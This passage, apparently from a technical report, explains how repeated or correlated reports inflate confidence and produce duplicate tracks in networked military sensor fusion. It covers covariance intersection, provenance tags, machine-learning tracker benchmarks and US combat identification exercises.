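The rule gives 80% when A and B have independent reports and share only the prior, and 17% when B has only a copy of A's report. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) uses the equivalent rule for the positions of moving targets and notes that tracking the shared information usually takes a lot of computation.

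### How a report returns to its sender

Unit A's radar picks up a faint contact, and A sends its track to unit B. B has no contact of its own, but its computer smooths A's track, projects it forward and passes it to unit C under a new number. C relays it over a second network that A also receives. A now receives a track with an unfamiliar number, a recent time stamp and a slightly different position, and nothing in the message identifies A's radar as the source. The track closely matches A's own in the association test, so A's computer counts its own report as confirmation from another unit.

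*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) gives the two usual names for mistaking repeated reports for independent confirmation, "rumor propagation" and "data incest". Military researchers published in the digital library of SPIE, an optics and photonics society, call it "self-intoxication" when a platform's own data comes back to it. They trace it to data links that cannot carry the data's full pedigree, the record of where it came from.

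Treating the returned report as independent also overstates the track's accuracy. If two independent estimates each have a variance of 100 m², the usual formula adds their inverses: 1/P = 1/100 + 1/100, so P = 50 m². If the second estimate is a copy of the first, P should still be 100 m². Combining them with the usual formula leaves the position unchanged, because both estimates give the same position, but shrinks the circle of uncertainty around it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) works through the same case with a variance of 1.

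A then sends out the track with its false variance of 50, and the next round trip reduces it to 25. After ten round trips, the stated standard deviation has fallen from 10 m to about 0.3 m without a single new measurement. (A real filter adds some variance between updates to allow for manoeuvres, which limits the fall.)

Information can also be counted twice without travelling in a circle. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, simulates two sensors and two fusion centres. Sensor 1 reports directly to the main centre and also to a second centre, which merges the data with sensor 2's and forwards the result. The main centre's tracks had a lower stated variance with this arrangement than without sensor 1's link to the second centre, although the measurements were the same. The tutorial interprets this as a sign of overconfidence, which is probably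 right, but it doesn't compare the stated variance with the actual errors.

Removing the link also deprives the second centre of sensor 1's data. Armed forces add relays and alternative routes so that a network can survive jamming and the loss of a unit, but each added route is another way for a centre to receive old information and mistake it for new.

### Partly shared information

Exact copies are the simplest case, but more often two tracks share only some of their data. In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) write the information in each track (the inverse of its variance) as 1/a + 1/g for track 1 and 1/b + 1/g for track 2, where g is the variance of the shared part and a and b are the variances of the separate parts. Adding the two gives 1/a + 1/b + 2/g, which counts the shared part twice.

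If a, b and g are all 200 m², each track has a variance of 100 m². The correct combined variance is 200/3, or about 67 m², but the simple sum gives 50 m².

A receiver that has g can subtract the surplus. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) does this for a small network in which one estimate reaches a later node by several paths. That node adds the two latest estimates and subtracts the early one, which removes the double counting completely. The paper also describes a network in which exact removal is impossible, because a node can only subtract an estimate that it has or can reconstruct from other messages.

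Shared information is harder to subtract when the target is moving. Between reports, each tracker adds process noise to its whole estimate. Forsling and colleagues show that the shared part then no longer appears as a separate term, so after several updates a unit cannot simply subtract the old shared information, even if it knows the estimate contains it.

### From false confidence to duplicate tracks

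An understated variance eventually affects the number of tracks as well, because the size of the gate depends on the tracks' stated variance, and a variance that is too low makes the gate too small.

For example, fusion software might compare a new report from an independent radar with a track whose true standard deviation is 50 m along each axis, a variance of 2,500 m². With correct variances, a 99% gate rejects 1% of true matches. If the software's combined variance is only a fraction r of the true value, the gate rejects a share of 0.01^r. Each round trip halves the track's stated variance.

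| Round trips | Variance claimed by the track | True matches rejected, new radar accurate to 50 m | True matches rejected, new radar accurate to 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 m² | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,250 m² | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 625 m² | 6% | 28% |
| 3 | 313 m² | 7% | 48% |

The more accurate radar has more of its reports rejected because its own variance is small, so the size of the gate depends almost entirely on the track's understated variance. After three round trips, nearly half of the radar's correct reports about the aircraft fall outside the gate, and each rejected report may start a duplicate track.

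A track whose calculated variance is too small also responds too little to new measurements. A Kalman filter, the standard tracking filter, moves its prediction toward each measurement by a fraction P/(P + R) of the gap between them, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. When both are 2,500 m², the filter closes half the gap. If P has fallen to 313 m² and R stays the same, it closes only 11%.

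Forsling and colleagues simulated the result with road vehicles. A truck and a car tracked a van turning left at a junction and exchanged their tracks. When the car's computer ignored the correlation between the two tracks, the combined track was fairly accurate at first. Its calculated uncertainty then became too small, so new measurements had too little effect and the track overshot the turn. This was a single run, though Forsling and colleagues call it typical. If an air-defence tracker overshot a turning aircraft in this way, the new detections would fall outside its gate. The tracker could then start a second track on the real path while the old one continued in a straight line.

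Link 16 could spread the error further, because each unit calculates track quality from its own error estimate. A unit that has counted the same data several times could therefore take over reporting from a unit with a better track.

### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a way to combine two estimates without knowing how much information they share. Forsling and colleagues note that the basic ideas had already appeared under the name Gaussian intersection. Covariance intersection (CI) computes

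P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their covariances, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The software usually picks the ω that makes P smallest by some measure, such as the sum of the variances.

When covariance intersection (CI) fuses an estimate of variance 100 with its own copy, the fused variance P satisfies 1/P = ω/100 + (1−ω)/100 = 1/100, so P is 100 whatever the weight ω. When the two estimates share only part of their information, CI gives 1/P = ω/a + (1−ω)/b + 1/g, where a and b are the variances of the unshared parts and g is the variance of the shared part, which is counted exactly once.

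CI is safe because the variance it computes is never smaller than the true variance of the error, provided the same holds for the two inputs. To prove this in one dimension, let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two estimates, and P the variance CI computes. CI gives the estimates the weights ωP/σ₁² and (1−ω)P/σ₂². The standard deviation of the combined error is largest when the two errors always point the same way, and is then P(ω/σ₁ + (1−ω)/σ₂). The square of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the squares, so the variance of the error is at most P²(ω/σ₁² + (1−ω)/σ₂²). The expression in brackets is P⁻¹, so this limit equals P. Forsling and colleagues prove the same for any number of dimensions.

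This safety reduces precision, because 1/a and 1/b, the information unique to each track, count for only part of their value. In the example with three parts of 200 m², CI gives a variance of 100 m², while the correct figure is 67 m². *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this weakness to CI treating all its data as totally correlated, so it cannot exploit independent information. Fusing data from ten independent radars with a variance of 100 m² each should give 10 m², but CI still gives 100 m².

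The loss is much smaller when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose two radars look at an aircraft from perpendicular directions, each accurate to 6 m in range and 175 m sideways. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a standard deviation of 6.0 m along each axis. CI gives 8.5 m, which is still far smaller than the 175 m sideways error of either radar alone.

Forsling and colleagues report a proof that no rule as safe as CI can give a tighter bound when the correlation is completely unknown. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) claims that CI is optimal where each estimate covers only part of the state. Improving on CI without making it less safe therefore requires some knowledge of how the tracks are related. In *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck describe a less conservative alternative for decentralized networks.

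The same caution can be dangerous when the question is whether a missile exists at all. The counterpart of CI for probabilities takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds. Three copies of a 17% report correctly give 17%, but three independent reports also give 17%, when the correct probability is 99%. If an air-defence system used this rule everywhere, repeated data would rarely cause false alarms, but the system would also lose the main benefit of having several sensors.

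### Where the guarantee fails in practice

*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mobile-phone base stations that also track drones, with separate operators sharing finished tracks. In one simulation, the researchers held the accuracy of each track constant and raised the correlation between the tracks' errors. Fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident. With covariance intersection (CI), the true errors stayed within the stated uncertainty on average at every correlation level tested, as the theory predicts.

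Their results on single trackers are more worrying, because CI is only as safe as the estimates it receives. When the drones manoeuvred much more than the motion model expected, trackers with a fixed, hand-tuned setting had squared errors averaging 3.9 times the predicted value. The region that should have contained the drone's true state 95% of the time did so 66% of the time. Calibrating the trackers on recorded radar data reduced the error ratio to 1.1 and raised coverage to 90%. In the full simulation with strong manoeuvres, which used both CI and calibration, coverage was still just under 90%. The tests involved few flight paths and no military radar. Even so, CI cannot make up for trackers that underestimate their errors, and combat aircraft often manoeuvre in ways that could cause this.

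CI also acts too late to prevent association errors. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) applies it to tracks exchanged between drones, but only after a gate has checked that the tracks belong to the same target. If an earlier step has made one track overconfident, the gate may reject a true match, and the two tracks are then never fused.

Another limitation of CI is that a single weight also discounts a unit's information about areas that no other unit has observed. *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) finds this when it uses CI to merge maps from several robots. In air defence, the equivalent would be giving less weight to the only radar with a view into a valley.

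Even under CI, repeated reports can shift a track's position. In a study published by SPIE, researchers repeatedly fused the same estimate into a track as if it were a new measurement each time. Two methods that normally perform better than CI, information matrix fusion and sampling covariance intersection, understated the track's uncertainty. CI's variance settled at that of the repeated estimate, as it should. But all three methods moved the track towards the repeated estimate. If the track and the repeated estimate have the same variance and ω is 0.5, each repeat moves the track half the remaining distance, so three repeats move it 87.5% of the way. One wrong report, repeated often enough, can therefore pull an accurate track away from the aircraft, even though the stated variance never falls.

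### Provenance tags

The other approach is to attach a provenance tag to each track, listing the sensors and measurements behind it, so that A can recognize its own radar data when it returns. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* explains that exact fusion requires this record for each new piece of information a unit sends or receives.

A full tag can be longer than the track report itself. If five radars each contribute a detection every ten seconds for a minute, the tag has to list 30 detections. With 8 bits for the sensor's number and 16 for the time, that takes 720 bits. A complete track report takes 432 bits, because it has 6 numbers for position and velocity in three dimensions and 21 for the distinct entries of their covariance matrix, at 16 bits each. Link 16 leaves out the covariance matrix to save space. For 200 tracks updated every 12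 seconds, the tags alone would need 12,000 bits per second.

A shorter tag could use one bit per radar, or 25 bits in a network of 25 radars. A could then detect that a track included its own data and ignore the report, but it would lose any new measurements that B had added. Instead, A could use CI for tagged tracks and ordinary fusion for the rest, which would limit the loss of precision to tracks that might contain repeats.

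Channel filters don't need such tags. Each unit records, for each neighbour, the information that both already have, and subtracts it when a new estimate arrives. This works well if there is only one path between any two units. With many paths, information can reach both neighbours by a route that neither has recorded, and exact methods become cumbersome and computationally demanding.

Units can also send less processed data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends exchanging innovations (the differences between new measurements and a tracker's predictions) and their covariances where possible. Innovations are closer to independent than finished tracks, which contain all the information the tracker has accumulated. The textbook also recommends regularly checking whether errors match the stated variances, since a persistent mismatch may reveal a correlation that the designers missed.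 Neither measure helps much with equipment that sends only finished tracks.

### Different sensors, same mistake

False corroboration can arise even when every report is new and every tag is correct. Two radars may both detect the same flock of birds, two cameras running the same trained classifier may both mistake a balloon for a drone, and radars that interfere with each other may show false targets at the same time. The tags would correctly list two sensors and two measurements, so software that relied on them would treat the reports as independent even though they have a common cause.

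Suppose each of two sensors reports a missile 80% of the time when one is present and 4% of the time when none is, which gives the likelihood ratio of 20 used above. Now suppose half of each sensor's false reports come from a cause that affects both. If the first report is false, the chance that the second sensor also gives a false report is about 52% instead of 4%. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.52, or about 1.5. It raises the probability of a missile from 17% to 24%, while software that assumes independence would calculate 80%.

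Covariance intersection (CI) doesn't solve this either, because it combines estimates of an object's position on the assumption that the object exists. Its guarantee also fails if both sensors have the same constant offset and their stated variances don't account for it. If two radars both place an aircraft 300 m too far north, they will give matching positions, and the combined track will have the same error.

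An operator who hears several units report a missile must judge, as the software must, whether the reports are independent, and people too often neglect shared sources. Several Patriot batteries seemed to confirm a missile before a shootdown over Iraq in 2003. The number of units reporting it would not have shown whether their reports had a common cause.

Engineers can measure this kind of dependence only by comparing the sensors' reports from the same moments. Graf shows that separate accuracy figures are not enough, because two sensors with identical error patterns can be independent, while two with quite different patterns can still err together. False alarms allow a fairly direct test. In 10,000 observations with no missile present, two independent sensors with a 4% false-alarm rate would both report a missile about 16 times. With the common cause in the example, they would both do so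 about 208 times.

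## Benchmarks and simulations: what machine learning changes

The association test described earlier uses a gate that engineers calculate from expected sensor errors. Trained models instead use examples to learn which reports belong together. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are recorded or simulated scenes with known true positions. But many papers publish only a combined score, so readers have to work out the effect on the count themselves.

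### How one object produces two outputs

A trained detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the surplus by keeping the box with the highest confidence, deleting every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the boxes that are left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

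The same procedure can merge boxes from different platforms, as in *MMUSV-Sim* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which simulates unmanned boats that share their detections. A given position error affects small objects most. If two boxes for the same object have equal length L and are offset lengthwise by a distance d, their IoU is (L − d)/(L + d). With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure keeps both boxes, and so counts the object twice, once d exceeds L/3. That takes an error of 100 m for a 300-metre cargo ship, but only 1.7 m for a 5-metre boat and 17 cm for a half-metre drone.

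Other systems merge detections by distance. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026), which tracks objects across several cameras, merges detections of the same class within a radius set for that class. An object can appear twice because the radius is too small, or because one camera's classifier labels it a van and another's labels it a lorry. *VeriFuse* (2026) points out that fixed geometric rules cannot establish why two detectors disagree. Two boxes may be 2 m apart because a sensor is misaligned or because there are two objects.

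Software can also match objects by their appearance in camera images. A neural network converts each picture of an object into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give pictures of the same object more similar embeddings than pictures of different objects. The software then treats pictures with sufficiently similar embeddings as showing the same object. This can fail when the viewpoints differ a lot. *FFBL-Coop* (Wu and Bai, 2026) illustrates how one vehicle can have different embeddings and different estimated positions in two platforms' views. Software that relies on appearance would then count it as two vehicles. It might also count several identical fighters in a formation as one, because their embeddings may be too similar to tell apart.

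Transformer trackers learn the comparison itself. The tracker has a fixed number of slots, called queries, that can each represent one object. An operation called attention gives each slot a weighted mix of the new sensor data, and training sets how the network calculates the weights. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot and treats any other slot that reports the same object as an error. The network therefore learns to produce one output per object, but this is not guaranteed in use, when there is no list of true objects to pair with the slots.

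Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, tested a tracker with and without a one-to-one rule. The tracker builds a table with a row for each track and a column for each detection, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, a procedure called Sinkhorn normalization. Two tracks' weights for the same detection therefore cannot add up to more than 1. When Liu and Dai normalized only the rows, both tracks could have a weight of 0.9 for the same detection, and a single echo could sustain both. In their hardest simulated setting, the average number of false objects per frame rose from about 0.25 to 1.3. They did not separate duplicates from spurious tracks, but removing a rule against sharing detections should mainly produce duplicates.

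When platforms share slots, a failed match can directly create a duplicate. In Wu and Bai's tracker, a car places objects reported by a roadside unit or a drone into free slots and refines them with its own camera data before comparing them with its existing tracks. If an object matches a track, it takes over the track's number and the old slot stops reporting. If the tracker misses a match, the object gets a new number and both slots keep reporting the same vehicle.

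### Which scores penalize a duplicate

The simplest tracking score, identity switches, counts how often the track matched to an object changes. If an aircraft's track number changes from 12 to 31, the count rises by one. It does not rise when a duplicate track runs steadily beside the original.

Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines switches with other errors:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects

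AMOTA averages a version of this over several detection levels. HOTA, or higher-order tracking accuracy, is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score. The detection score is the number of matched objects divided by the total number of matched objects, missed objects and false detections. The association score measures how consistently each track stays with the same object over time.

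GOSPA (generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment) pairs tracks with objects one to one and adds up three errors, which *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) lists as localization, missed-object and false-object error. In its commonest form,

GOSPA = sum of distances between pairs + (c/2) × (missed + false)

where c is a cut-off distance beyond which a track and an object do not count as a pair. The older OSPA charges c for each unit of difference between the number of tracks and the number of objects, adds the distances between pairs (none counted as more than c), and divides the total by the larger of the two numbers.

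Suppose ten widely spaced aircraft are in the air, all matched positions are exact, c is 2, and the picture stays the same throughout:

| Picture | Symbols | Ambiguity | GOSPA | OSPA | MOTA | HOTA | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One duplicate | 11 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| One spurious track | 11 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.18 | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| One aircraft missed | 9 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.20 | 90% | 95% | 0 |
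| One missed, one duplicate | 10 | 1.11 | 2 | 0.20 | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| Every aircraft duplicated | 20 | 2.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 71% | 0 |

GOSPA, MOTA and HOTA all penalize a duplicate track, but only ambiguity, the military measure, distinguishes it from a spurious one. GOSPA also gives the same penalty for one aircraft too many as for one too few. HOTA is still 71% when the screen shows twenty aircraft instead of ten, a score many readers would consider respectable.

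Average precision (AP), the usual score for detectors, can fail to reflect duplicate boxes. It ranks all boxes by confidence and measures what share are correct at each point down the list. If every aircraft has a correct box and a duplicate, and every duplicate has a lower confidence than every correct box, AP is still 100% or very nearly so. A display threshold set between the two groups would hide the duplicates, but AP doesn't specify a threshold, and if it is set too low, the operator sees two boxes for every aircraft.

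### Learned trackers against classical ones

*Next Generation Multitarget Trackers* (2021) compared MT3, an early transformer tracker, with PMBM, one of the random-finite-set filters. Their total GOSPA errors on one simulated task were almost equal, at 1.277 for MT3 and 1.267 for PMBM, but MT3 was better for counting aircraft. It had about half the false-object error (0.094 against 0.195) and missed fewer objects, though it located them less accurately.

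Liu and Dai repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 with a successor, Track-MT3, and their own tracker, CNSF, which puts learned association inside a filter that updates each track step by step. They simulated one sensor in three settings, with 50 test sequences in each. The easy setting starts with six targets, a 95% chance of detecting each one and an average of five false detections per frame. The hard one starts with ten targets, an 85% chance of detection and 15 false detections. In this table of GOSPA errors, lower is better, and the last column adds a penalty for changes of identity:

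| Tracker | Type | Easy | Hard | Average of three settings | Average with identity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | classical | 0.58 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| δ-GLMB (a labelled random-finite-set filter) | classical | 0.25 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| PMBM | classical | 0.27 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Track-MT3 | transformer | 0.61 | 1.68 | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| CNSF | learned and classical parts | 0.17 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

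Track-MT3 beat the classical filters in the hard setting but did much worse than two of them in the easy one. The identity penalty also raised its error more than theirs. CNSF had the lowest error throughout, which suggests that learned association works best when a conventional filter still maintains the tracks.

A lower score did not always mean a better count, however. In the hard setting, CNSF beat Track-MT3 only because it located objects more accurately, with a localization error of 0.65 against 0.74. It missed slightly more objects and reported slightly more false ones (0.25 per frame against 0.21).

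The comparison favored each side in different ways. Liu and Dai gave the classical filters the true noise and detection settings, which no real unit has. But they also limited how many possible explanations these filters could keep, to eight for multiple hypothesis tracking, and trained the learned trackers on simulations of the same kind as the test. The results don't show how the ranking would change with an unfamiliar radar.

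Trained models can also replace a single step of a classical tracker. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) injected three targets into a sequence of 50 radar maps of the sea. A transformer detector and a standard threshold detector were each paired with the same tracking filter, which performed better with the transformer in every scenario. The transformer marks each map cell where it detects a target, and a clustering step joins neighbouring cells into one detection. If the gap between a ship's marked cells is too wide, the ship can still produce two detections.

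*IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) kept the classical tracker and added a transformer that predicts each object's next position. It reports better tracking on real car-radar data than standard motion models achieve alone. Better predictions should mean fewer broken tracks when an object turns, but they would not correct a misaligned sensor.

### Adding position errors and delays

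Few open datasets contain tracks from several military sensors. The closest substitute is data from cooperative perception, in which civilian road vehicles exchange what their sensors detect. This exchange has the same basic steps as military track sharing.

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a thousand simulations of a 5 km motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. The simulations varied the share of vehicles that send reports and the accuracy of the vehicles' satellite positions. The software matched tracks by plain distance and fused them by covariance intersection. When the standard deviation of the satellite error rose from 0.5 m to 2 m, the number of "ghost objects" rose sharply, but the share of real vehicles that the software placed within 5 m of their true position fell by only about 2%.

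A ghost in this study is any output that has no real vehicle assigned to it or lies more than 5 m from the one assigned. Ghosts therefore include duplicates, tracks that mix data from two vehicles, and real vehicles plotted far from their true positions. Some ghosts appeared even with accurate data. The association rule does not allow two tracks from the same sender to join the same object, so if two of a sender's tracks lie close together, the receiver can match only one and must leave the other on the map. The Link 16 simulation described earlier had a similar weakness, because each local track could match only one remote track.

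In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), the same group counted the objects directly. Half the vehicles sent reports, and the researchers added one source of error at a time. With accurate sensors, a satellite error of 2 m produced on average about one extra object in each 50 m band of distance from the receiving car. With noisy sensors (a standard deviation of about 5 m at 100 m), there were about four extra objects. If 60 vehicles per kilometre is the total for all lanes, each band should hold about six vehicles, counting 50 m of road ahead and 50 m behind, so the software would have reported about seven in the first case and ten in the second. Raising the satellite error from zero to 2 m reduced the share of vehicles found by around 3%, so that share alone would not have revealed the inflated count.

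This result depends heavily on the association method. Plain distance ignores each track's stated error, so the gate described earlier would probably have joined more of the noisy tracks. But the gate would also have merged more neighbouring cars.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CoAnchor*, tested learned fusion on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two real vehicles, and scored it by average precision at an overlap of 0.5. They delayed the second vehicle's data by 200 milliseconds and added random errors to the vehicles' positions and headings, with standard deviations of 0.6 m and 0.6°. V2X-ViT, a well-known transformer method, scored 78.3 without these errors and 53.8 with them. Four other published methods scored between 51.8 and 58.2 with the errors. A single vehicle using only its own data scored 59.9 or 62.2, depending on the detector, so all five methods would have done better without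 the shared data.

CoAnchor, the method Li and colleagues propose, scored 67.0 under the same conditions. It checks whether an object reported by another vehicle still agrees with what the receiving vehicle currently detects, and gives less weight to pairs that drift apart. In the researchers' example images, other methods both duplicate and miss vehicles in the same scene. Li and colleagues did not count the duplicates, so their results do not show how much each error contributed to the fall in AP.

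In one of their pilot tests, with a delay of 100 milliseconds and no position error to correct, adding a step that corrects the vehicles' relative position lowered AP from 78.8 to 73.2. Like the registration methods described earlier, this step relies on correctly paired objects, and a few wrong pairs can distort the whole estimate.

Other tests also found that fusion can do worse than no fusion when position errors are large. In *mmCooper* (2025), one older method did worse than no fusion on a road dataset once the position error exceeded 0.2 m. In the *MMUSV-Sim* boat simulation, sharing laser scans raised AP from 64 to 81 when positions were exact, but under the strongest position noise every sharing method did worse than a single boat.

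Misalignment between platforms can lower tracking scores less than detection scores. Wu and Bai rotated one platform's data by 1° on V2X-Seq, a dataset that pairs a car with roadside cameras. The detection score (AP) fell from 54.8 to 49.4, but the tracking score (AMOTA) fell only from 61.1 to 60.4, and identity switches went from 70 to 67. The tracker stores which of the other platform's tracks it has already matched to its own, which probably explains the stability. Even without the rotation, its output at the scored setting contained 551 false objects and omitted 2,000 real ones. Comparing only the totals would show an undercount and hide the false objects.

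The tracker made 49 identity switches with full appearance data and 199 when the roadside unit sent only boxes, while AP fell much less, from 54.9 to 50.6. This is the study's most relevant result for military networks because Link 16 also sends positions and identities without appearance data. A military network that adopted a learned tracker but kept its old message formats could lose much of the tracker's benefit.

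These figures transfer only partly to military radar because the distances are much greater. An angular error of 0.6° displaces an object 70 m away by 0.7 m, but it displaces an aircraft tracked at 100 km by about 1 km. Military radars therefore need much better alignment, which they presumably have.

### Drones and mixed sensors

Gurung and Sathananthan's study (2026), *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals*, is more relevant to air defence. They emulated a mobile-phone base station that detects drones by the echoes of a phone's signal, and judged it by what a counter-drone command system needs, including a stable identity for each drone. In runs with one drone, the original tracker used an average of 2.6 track numbers. It started a new track from any detection that fell outside existing gates, so a second detection in the same interval could create another track.

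With three drones, detection was no longer the main difficulty. In 74% of measurement intervals, two drones shared the same nearest detection. One drone had a detection available in 73% of intervals, but the tracker followed that drone only 13% of the time. The researchers found that part of the failure came from the test. The emulator ran far more slowly than the real sensor would, while two settings used ordinary clock time. When the researchers scored the same detections on the sensor's timeline, coverage rose from 14.6% to 41.5%, and a different kind of error dominated the GOSPA error score. The tracker still sometimes kept several track numbers for one drone at once.

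This emulation used a classical tracker with one transmitter and one receiver, not a network of sensors. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) did combine different sensors, a radar and a camera, and reduced the rate of missed objects to between 0.25% and 0.30%. The false-positive rate was between 4.2% and 4.5%, which the paper attributes to imperfect matching of radar and camera detections. In one example, a spurious radar object became a spurious person in the fused picture.

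Public drone datasets now include radar, laser scanners, microphones and radio receivers as well as cameras, but more sensors do not necessarily make a harder test. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary and thermal cameras that hardly ever disagreed. A rule for discounting conflicting sensors performed no better there than plain averaging. A fusion method can score well on a benchmark like this without being tested on the sensor disagreements that create duplicates.

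### The 2021 Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave an early public warning about trained models in this role. He described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, and Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program started with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. A second sensor then supplied views of several missiles from almost directly above. With these, the program's accuracy was about 25%, but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

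The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which mattered most. He also gave no sample size. Still, the combination of low accuracy and high confidence is particularly harmful in fusion, because a system using Bayes' rule treats the stated confidence as correct. Starting from even odds, two independent reports at 90% combine to odds of 81:1, or about 99%. If such reports are right only a quarter of the time, the correct odds are 1:9, or 10%.

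Researchers have since reproduced this kind of drop under controlled conditions and found ways to limit it. On the two-vehicle dataset, V2X-ViT lost about 24 points when position errors and delay were combined, while CoAnchor lost about 11. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that learned alignment works poorly when errors are larger than those training prepared it to handle. However, these results are for car detection and don't establish how well current military classifiers handle a new sensor.

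Military use has grown much faster than the public evidence on accuracy. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for some targeting errors. A count of strikes does not measure how often the software recognized a target correctly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes an official who favours narrow uses, in which operators have a good idea of what the result should be and can check it. An operator following two airliners could do that, but few people would have an independent idea of the correct total during a raid by fifty drones.

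### Classified sensors and real adversaries

Armed forces rarely publish how their radars' errors vary with range, weather and jamming, or which gate settings their software uses, so outside researchers choose these values themselves. The motorway simulations gave about one extra object per band or about four, depending on the assumed sensor noise. A wrong assumption about a classified radar could therefore make the estimated number of extra objects several times too high or too low.

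Most injected errors are also random, independent and zero on average. An opponent who uses decoys, jamming or false messages tries to produce errors with none of these properties. Several sensors may then be wrong in the same way at the same moment, and the worst errors may come when the crew has least time to check them. A tracker's average score under random noise is poor evidence of how it would perform under these conditions. Opponents also change their methods after seeing what works, so a benchmark can become outdated if no one updates it.

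Benchmark scenes are also unusually busy. Liu and Dai's simulations start with six to ten targets, whereas an air-defence crew may go weeks without an attacker in the sky. A false-object rate measured among ten targets cannot be converted into false alarms per month, because that number depends on the birds, weather, civilian traffic and faulty equipment at a particular site. Measuring it requires recordings from that site.

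## Field exercises and official tests: how often duplicates occur

In 1999 the US armed forces tested how well real units sharing real tracks agreed on what was in the air. The figures are classified, and public accounts of that exercise and its successors don't give the number of tracks per aircraft. They do explain why duplicates occurred and what the Pentagon spent on reducing them, and they suggest that duplicates were common enough to interfere with air defence.

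### The combat identification exercises

The All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team (ASCIET) ran exercises to reduce fratricide, the killing of friendly forces by mistake. Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes the September 1995 exercise, held over the Gulf of Mexico and an army range in Mississippi. F-16s and F-111s played the attackers, and F-14s, F-15s, F/A-18s and AV-8s defended. The crews of two Aegis cruisers and of Patriot and Hawk missile batteries had to tell the two sides apart, using data links to the fighters and to radar aircraft. The planners deliberately made this difficult by having some friendly jets fly out to a point over the Gulf and then head inland, as if launched from a carrier, towards the same range as the attackers.

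Stone calls data the product of the exercise, but he wrote before the analysts had finished and gives no results.

The best public account of results is Masinsin's *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (2000), which covers ASCIET 99. Masinsin could not print the classified figures, so he graded the shared picture by colour. Yellow meant minor harm to the mission and red meant significant harm.

| Quality | What it required | Grade |
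|---|---|---|
| Completeness | at least one track on each aircraft formation | yellow |
| Commonality | every unit shows the track in the same place, with the same identity, at the same time | from yellow-green to yellow-red, differing between land and water |
| Clarity | no redundant tracks | red |
| Continuity of identity | an identified aircraft keeps its identity | red |

By these grades, the units were better at finding aircraft than at counting them. Masinsin also quotes a finding that operators and observers saw a "high incidence of redundant tracks". He was a Marine Corps major arguing for a better system, and he assigned the colours by his own judgement, so red could mean 1.2 tracks per aircraft or 2. His definition of clarity covers only duplicates, so the number of spurious tracks is unknown.

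The red grade for identity is at least as worrying. Hostile aircraft that manoeuvred sharply or dropped below radar coverage often went back to "unknown". Friendly tracks also became attached to hostile groups, mainly because the software swapped tracks or matched them wrongly. Bath had preferred duplicates to swaps because of this risk, but the 1999 units had both.

ASCIET became the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team (JCIET) in 2000. According to the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003), instruments on aircraft, ships and ground vehicles recorded each platform's position over time and matched every simulated shot to its target. Controllers could then remove the "dead" from the exercise, and analysts could trace mistaken engagements back through the voice calls, data links and displays that preceded them. The team wrote a first report within 45 days and a final one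 later, and briefed the Joint Staff, the services and senior commanders. The budget document lists what the analysts studied, including fratricide, missed targets and lost chances to shoot, but gives no rates.

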